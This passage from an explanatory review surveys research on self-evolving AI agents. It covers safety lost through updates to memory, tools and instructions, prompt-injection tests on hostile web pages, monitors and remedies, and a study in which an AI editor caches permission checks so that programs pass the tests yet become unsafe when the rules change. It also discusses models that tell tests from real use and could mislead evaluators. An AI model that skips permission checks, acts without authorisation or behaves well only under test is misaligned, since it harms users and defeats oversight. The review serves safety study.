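The updating agents failed 32.2% of these versions and the others failed 24.3%. If updates made no difference, the first two rows should be about equal, but the first is more than twice the second. This is good evidence that updating caused some of the failures. The increase of about eight percentage points is more informative than the comparison between 43.9% and zero, but it still comes from a deliberate search for failures, so it doesn't show how often they would happen in ordinary use. Many versions were rewrites of the same test, so the result is less certain than it would be with 3,435 unrelated tests.

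The experiment has two other weaknesses. Kimi K2.5 rewrote the tests and judged the results, but it was also one of the three models tested. The comparison also measures only the combined effect of an agent's updates. To find out whether a particular note or tool caused the loss of safety, the researchers would need to test an otherwise identical agent without it, which they left for later work.

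Across 720 tests, updates to tools led to failures in 55.8% of tool cases, compared with 38.8% for standing instructions and 37.1% for memory. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when the tool should have hidden them by default. Such a mistake can recur whenever the agent uses the tool.

### A case in which agents became safer

In February 2026, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with past actions and ratings on 11 newer models. Some of the researchers had also worked on the misevolution study, so this wasn't a fully independent check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no unsafe choices with or without the history. The other ten models made more unsafe choices with it, and in customer service their rate rose from at most 10% to at least 90%. In the sales cases,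 however, these ten already made unsafe choices at least 40% of the time without any history. Agents that reused their own tools on sensitive tasks also went wrong in 24% to 56% of cases.

The same report describes agents that edited their own standing instructions without becoming less safe. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal AI agents, and spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a discussion forum for such agents. Liu and colleagues then gave one agent's edited instructions to four models and tested each model on 30 web pages containing hostile instructions aimed at AI agents.

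| Model | Successful attacks with the original instructions | Successful attacks with the self-edited instructions |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

The agents' reading material probably explains much of the difference. In both settings, their behavior became more like their recent experience. Of the forum's 100 most popular posts, 34 discussed safety awareness and another 12 discussed attacks, so the agent read a good deal of advice about being suspicious before it was tested for suspicion. In the customer-service cases, the agents had a history of good ratings for giving in to customers, and the test measured whether they would give in again.

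The tests also measured different kinds of safety. An agent might get better at ignoring hostile web pages and still give refunds too freely. The edited instructions were general advice, whereas the histories were examples of particular actions that had worked.

The evidence for the favourable result is weaker than for the unfavourable ones. It comes from a single set of instructions edited by an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1, and the other three models in the table received those instructions without having modified themselves. Two of the four models improved by only one case. Still, the result shows that self-modification doesn't always make agents less safe. An agent's starting instructions may also matter, since agents that began with strict security instructions mostly left them unchanged.

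### How well the remedies work

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each kind of update, but none restored an agent's original level of safety. After self-training, a short round of safety training recovered about 3.3 of the 4.5 percentage points that one model had lost on a test of harmful requests. Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Adding a safety instruction to the step that picks an answer in AFlow's workflow recovered about a quarter of the lost refusals.

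Warnings about outside software worked much better for some models than for others. When Liu and colleagues warned agents that downloaded code might be unsafe, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of accepting malicious projects fell from 86% to 3%, while Kimi K2's fell only from 88% to 87%. The warning also covered tools the agents had written themselves, but Claude's rate of unsafe reuse stayed at 40%. Warnings may be less effective at stopping agents from reusing their own unsafe code than from accepting unsafe code written by others.

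*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey drawing on 683 papers, reviews stronger remedies. One labels each memory with what its source has the authority to approve. In a test with 350 pairs of cases, this cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero without reducing success on authorised tasks. Another checks what agents write to and read from shared memory, which cut successful attacks from 38.2% to 0.9% on one benchmark.

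Many of these remedies were designed to stop attackers and may work less well against ordinary drift. A label can show that an instruction came from an unauthorized person, but it is less likely to help when the agent learns a misleading lesson from its own success with a legitimate customer.

*SafeEvolve*, a method from *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), deals more directly with what agents learn. It removes unsafe instructions from a skill before the agent saves it and later retires skills that lead to harm. Chen and colleagues report that it reduced the rate of harm carried into new sessions from 21.3% to 4%. Success on ordinary tasks hardly changed while the agents were learning, but in new sessions it fell from 53.3% to 40.7%, so the agents also lost some useful skills. When Zhao and colleagues included refusals in an agent's saved experience, the agent likewise became safer but turned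 down more harmless requests.

Overseers can also watch an agent's reasoning for signs that an update is about to cause harm. Das and colleagues built a monitor that caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs from Kimi K2.5 and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that came from tools. When the fault is inside a tool, the agent's reasoning for using it can look harmless.

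*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that the damage from updates tends to be concentrated in a few series of updates, so average performance can improve while some agents get much worse. Developers who test only a sample of their agents could easily miss the ones that get worse. The paper recommends testing each update on separate tasks, keeping edits small and saving old versions to return to.

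Restoring an old version of an agent is harder if the agent has already copied the bad lesson elsewhere. In one attack study that Chen and colleagues review, 80% of attacks that worked through a learned skill still succeeded after the researchers deleted the record behind that skill. Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing everything an agent has derived from a bad update, or on what happens when a repaired agent resumes updating itself. They propose letting a repaired agent make a set number of updates and then repeating the same safety tests.

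## Re-testing an agent that rewrites its own code

Developers could repeat the safety tests after every update so that they don't rely on outdated results. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), which describes an agent that edits its own software, suggests adding safety tests to the benchmark that each version takes before it may edit the next. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that such testing can keep a changing program safe, provided the system also has good rules for choosing which program to run after the tests.

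### A saved permission

Suppose a program fetches documents for a contractor, and before each fetch it checks with the company's permission service whether the contractor may see the document. The contractor's pass has a version number that changes whenever someone alters the pass. To cut costs, an AI editor rewrites the program so that it saves the result and repeats the check only when that number changes. At one set of prices in the study, a full permission check costs 12 units, while looking up the version number and fetching a document cost 1 each. A hundred requests would cost 1,300 units with a check every time but only about 210 with a saved result, and the cheaper program passes every test.

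Later, the company starts letting managers share their access. The contractor's access now depends on a manager's and should end when the manager loses hers. But when she does, nobody alters the contractor's pass, so its version number stays the same and the rewritten program keeps fetching documents. The original program would stop, because it checks with the permission service every time.

In this example, the test results go out of date because the rules around the program changed, even though the program itself has not changed since the tests. Self-modification still matters, because the new rule broke an assumption that the agent introduced in an earlier edit to its own code. Security engineers have distrusted saved permission decisions since at least the 1970s, so a specialist reading the code might have noticed the danger, but the tests could not reveal it because none of them included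 shared access.

### How the study works

Each run starts with a small program that handles permissions correctly. In each generation, a language model acting as editor reads a program and its test results, then writes two revisions. A selection rule then chooses whether the current program or one of the revisions runs next. In most runs, the editor's instructions are to cut costs while obeying every permission rule. The editor never changes, so this is self-modification only in the sense that a fixed part of the agent rewrites another part.

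The programs handle four kinds of permission: access to private data, writing files only inside an approved folder, approval to use a tool, and consent from a simulated user. Each test is a series of requests mixed with events such as a permission being withdrawn. In the main runs, 24 public tests give the editor feedback and determine which programs qualify. Another 24 tests are hidden and used only to measure the outcome.

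The test environment keeps its own record of what each program does, so a program can't hide an unauthorised action by leaving it out of its output. A program counts as safe if it does nothing unauthorised, and as fully correct only if it also completes the permitted work. A program that refuses every request is therefore safe but not fully correct.

### After the rules changed

Three models edited programs for four generations under the full set of tests. Zhang and colleagues then introduced either shared access or a rule that allowed a document's classification to rise above a person's clearance. After this change, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised were unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs mostly failed to complete permitted work, while Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct. The original program also stayed correct in all 72 runs.

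In 66 other runs, where the rules stayed the same, every program selected from GPT-5.6 Sol's work was fully correct, so it wasn't a careless editor. It may have found more of the savings that the tests allowed, including some that depended on facts the tests never varied. If so, a better editor could leave a program more likely to fail when the rules change. But in a further experiment with Casbin, an existing program for enforcing permissions, the lasting failures came from Sonnet's edits, so the editor's ability isn't the whole explanation.

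The faults were easy to repair. Once the public tests covered the new rule, models that kept editing the current program had a safe version running from the next generation onwards. Problems arose when the system kept an archive of past programs and chose among them by score. Zhang and colleagues varied which of the chosen programs had to pass the new tests.

| Which programs had to pass the new tests | Unsafe at the end, of 72 | Fully correct at the end, of 72 |
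|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 32 |
| Only the one chosen for editing | 22 | 32 |
| Only the one chosen to run | 0 | 72 |
| Both | 0 | 72 |

Testing the program chosen for editing did not change what ran. In 123 of the 132 cases where the old scores selected an unsafe program, a new revision that passed the tests was already available.

Going back to the last version that passed would not have been reliable either. From each run, Zhang and colleagues took the most recent program that had passed all the old tests. Under the new rules, 20 of these 72 programs were unsafe and another 15 made other mistakes. Developers therefore need to re-test saved versions before using them. Re-testing the programs chosen to run required about 23% more tests, and those programs still cost 36% less to run than the originals.

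### Old scores and available repairs

Zhang and colleagues then tried the same tasks in existing software for evolving code. They used the open-source system OpenEvolve and parts of another group's Darwin Gödel Machine. GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 4.5 edited programs in 48 new runs, with the new rule introduced after the eighth edit. In 22 runs, selection by old scores kept an unsafe program in place until the experiment ended at the hundredth edit, although the archive in each of those runs contained a correct program.

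In one run, an unsafe program from the third edit had an old score of 0.108 but scored zero on the new tests. The system selected programs by their old scores, so it was still choosing this one at the hundredth edit, even though the archive held correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits. When the researchers updated the scores, the system switched to the program from the thirteenth edit before the editor had written anything new.

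In this run, the new tests exposed the fault and the archive contained two repairs, but the faulty program kept running because the test results were not used to choose which program to run.

To measure the effect of updated scores, the researchers split each run after the twentieth edit and continued both branches to the sixtieth. They also wrote tests that combined events in ways the original tests had not.

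| Scores used for selection | Unsafe on the original tests, of 48 | Fully correct on the original tests | Unsafe on the new combinations | Fully correct on the new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| Updated | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |

One of the three remaining unsafe programs saved a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. After permissions changed, checking one request updated the shared number, which made an outdated decision about another request look current. No set of tests can cover every such combination, as the computability proofs suggest. A later edit can also undo an earlier fix. In one run that always used current tests to select a program, the chosen program was correct at edit 20, unsafe at 63, correct at 68 and unsafe again at 93.

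The researchers found no step for updating old scores in the parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine they used. The agent in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* also chooses its next starting point from recorded results. Relying on old scores is harmless while the benchmark stays the same, because the scores remain valid. It becomes a problem if developers add a safety test partway through and don't re-score the earlier programs.

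### When every candidate fails

A system with up-to-date tests still needs a rule for what to run when nothing passes. One common rule is to keep the current program, even if it has failed too. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 4.5 the same 42 faulty programs to repair. In 6 of GPT's cases and 8 of Sonnet's, both revisions failed along with the current program. In all 14 cases, keeping the current program left an unsafe one running, while returning to the original restored safety.

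The rules make that result almost certain, so it is more useful to know how often the situation arises. In another part of the study, no candidate passed in 25 of 432 recorded choices, and in 14 cases keeping the current program meant running an unsafe one. Those 14 came from only three runs, all edited by Qwen3 Coder, so the situation was uncommon but could persist for several generations.

Kicker's *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) describes a similar rule for a personal health assistant, which keeps its current instructions if no version of an update passes. In tests with two deliberately risky sets of instructions, the procedure rejected 20 of 21 attempts to adopt them. On one model, Qwen3-14B, the risky instructions led to violations in 39 and 55 of 140 simulated attacks, compared with 21 for the instructions the assistant kept. The rule prevented a large increase in violations but couldn't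 remove the existing ones.

A system can instead pause until a program passes. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding a requirement for receipts that no stored program met, including the original. The editors produced a correct program within one generation in 23 of 24 runs and within two in the remaining run. Pausing avoided the one generation in which the keep rule would have run an unsafe program, but the system did no work while paused.

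When a system can't safely stop, engineers can use the Simplex architecture, which was first proposed for upgrading control systems while they run. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues explain in *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties* that it pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simpler one that engineers have proved safe. A switch hands over to the simpler controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller couldn't keep it safe. With a water tank, for example, the switch must act while there is still time to prevent an overflow.

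This approach controls what runs, and it doesn't depend on the complex controller having passed a test. But the simple controller and the switch must both be correct, and Maderbacher and colleagues point out that much of the research assumes this without proving it.

The two kinds of safeguard can fail separately. When Kicker tested the software around its assistant, a request to save a draft reached the simulated email provider even though the assistant had permission only to read. The provider refused the request, but the assistant's own software should have stopped it earlier. Better instructions might have made such a request less likely, but the software would still have lacked the check.

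### Where the next repair starts

While a safe program runs, the editor can keep working on a better one, and it doesn't have to start from the program that is running. Zhang and colleagues had the three models that produced the 42 faulty programs try to repair them over six generations. Fourteen of the 42 runs still ended unsafe when the models edited the failed program, compared with one when they edited the original. Both groups received the same kind of feedback and used the same selection rule, and editing the original didn't automatically put it back into use.

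Starting from the original program made little difference to the stronger editors. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired all 42 programs from either starting point, and Sonnet 4.5 missed one when it edited the failed version and none when it edited the original. Most of the difference among the weaker models came from Qwen3 Coder. The starting point matters more for weaker editors, probably because an editor working on failed code has to recognise and remove a faulty assumption that the original never contained.

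One repair made a program safer but less efficient. In the test, a user agreed to let the program publish something, then withdrew consent after two requests. The original program carried out two more requests anyway. The repaired one compared its saved consent with the current state of the system and refused both. But each publication also changed that state, so the repaired program had to check with the user every time, which raised its cost on this test from 16 units to 50.

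### How much of the saving survives

In the largest part of the study, each method had 288 matched runs of 12 generations, with Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder as editors. The ordinary method used half of the public tests for the first three generations and all of them from the fourth onward.

| Method | Unsafe at the end, of 288 | Fully correct at the end, of 288 | Average cost saving |
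|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the current program | 65 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Edit the original | 10 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Block unauthorised actions from outside the program | 0 | 253 | 47.9% |
| Return to a stored program that passes current tests | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |
| Use all the tests from the start | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |

Part of the 60.9% saving came only from programs skipping checks they needed. With full testing, every final program was correct and the saving was still over 43%. An external block also stopped every unauthorised action, but 35 of the programs behind it failed to do some of their permitted work.

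These savings don't include the cost of testing. If each version handled only one batch of work, testing would cost more than the edits saved. When each version handled 100 batches, the total cost, including full testing, was about 37% lower than the cost of running the original.

Even when the instructions asked for clearer code and told the editor not to try to cut costs, 43 of the 288 runs that edited the current program ended unsafe.

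Testing only the final program can also miss earlier failures. In 66 runs edited by Sonnet 4.5, every final program was fully correct, but 39 runs had used an unsafe program at some point. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that restoring an earlier version doesn't undo what an agent has already done in the outside world, such as sending someone a confidential document. Lonkar therefore recommends limiting each new version's use at first, in addition to testing it and enforcing permission limits that no score can override.

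### How good the tests have to be

Zhang and colleagues assume that the tests give correct results under the conditions they cover. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DoppelVet*, show how an ordinary test can fail even under those conditions. In one simulated task, an agent must reach a destination without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. With either of two updates, the agent arrives in the same number of steps, but with one of them it knocks the sushi aside. A checker that measures only the score and the number of steps can't distinguish the two updates, whatever thresholds it uses.

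One method searches for a second update that the existing checker cannot tell apart from the first but that behaves differently, then has a language model compare what the two do. Over ten generations of updates, this cut the share of runs that got worse at any point from 30.4% to 0.4%. The comparison helps only if the search finds such an update and the difference shows in the agents' visible behavior.

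Other results suggest that tests of real agents are often much weaker than Zhang and colleagues'. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, safeguards cut the rate of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the rate of missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5%. The tests used to choose updates agreed with results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time. *ModularRSI* (2026) describes a self-improving system that checks each change automatically, has a model review it and then runs the new version on two randomly chosen tasks. If a fault appears in one task out of ten, both runs would miss it 81% of the time.

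### What the argument about advanced AI denies

The study's good results depend on several favourable conditions. The programs are small, their permission rules are exact, and there is usually a correct original to return to. The editor stays the same throughout, and the programs do not try to mislead their testers.

The argument that advanced AI can't be controlled conflicts most directly with the last of these conditions. In that argument, the system's aims conflict with its limits, so it would have a reason to behave well only during tests. None of the programs in the study had such aims. Some language models already have part of the ability needed to behave this way. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a release about an international scientific report, notes that some can tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.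 *Towards Smarter and Safer Self Improving AI*, a thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, warns that agents in self-improvement loops may learn to mislead their evaluators.

In this argument, the editor also changes. A system that improves its own way of making improvements could produce changes that its makers' tests were never designed to judge. Larger systems pose a similar problem, because they have more possible actions and therefore more that no test covers. Zhang and colleagues got mixed results when they tried a larger setting. They let models edit the notes and history that airline and retail assistants used, then tested the assistants on conversations in which a customer withdrew permission. With the ordinary method of editing the current version, assistants proposed an unauthorised change in 16 of 168 tests before editing and in 14 of 168 after six generations of it. Editing therefore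 produced no clear loss of safety here, but the assistants were already making this mistake beforehand.

The argument can hold even if a correct original exists. The original of a permission check, for example, may be a few lines of code that people can read. Developers of a large language model can keep earlier versions, but they can't establish that any of them was fully correct, so pausing may be their only trustworthy fallback.

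Zhang and colleagues separate three steps, and a deceptive system most threatens the first, finding the failure. If testers do find a failure, they can stop the system while they look for a repair, as long as they still control what runs and the system has not yet done anything irreversible.
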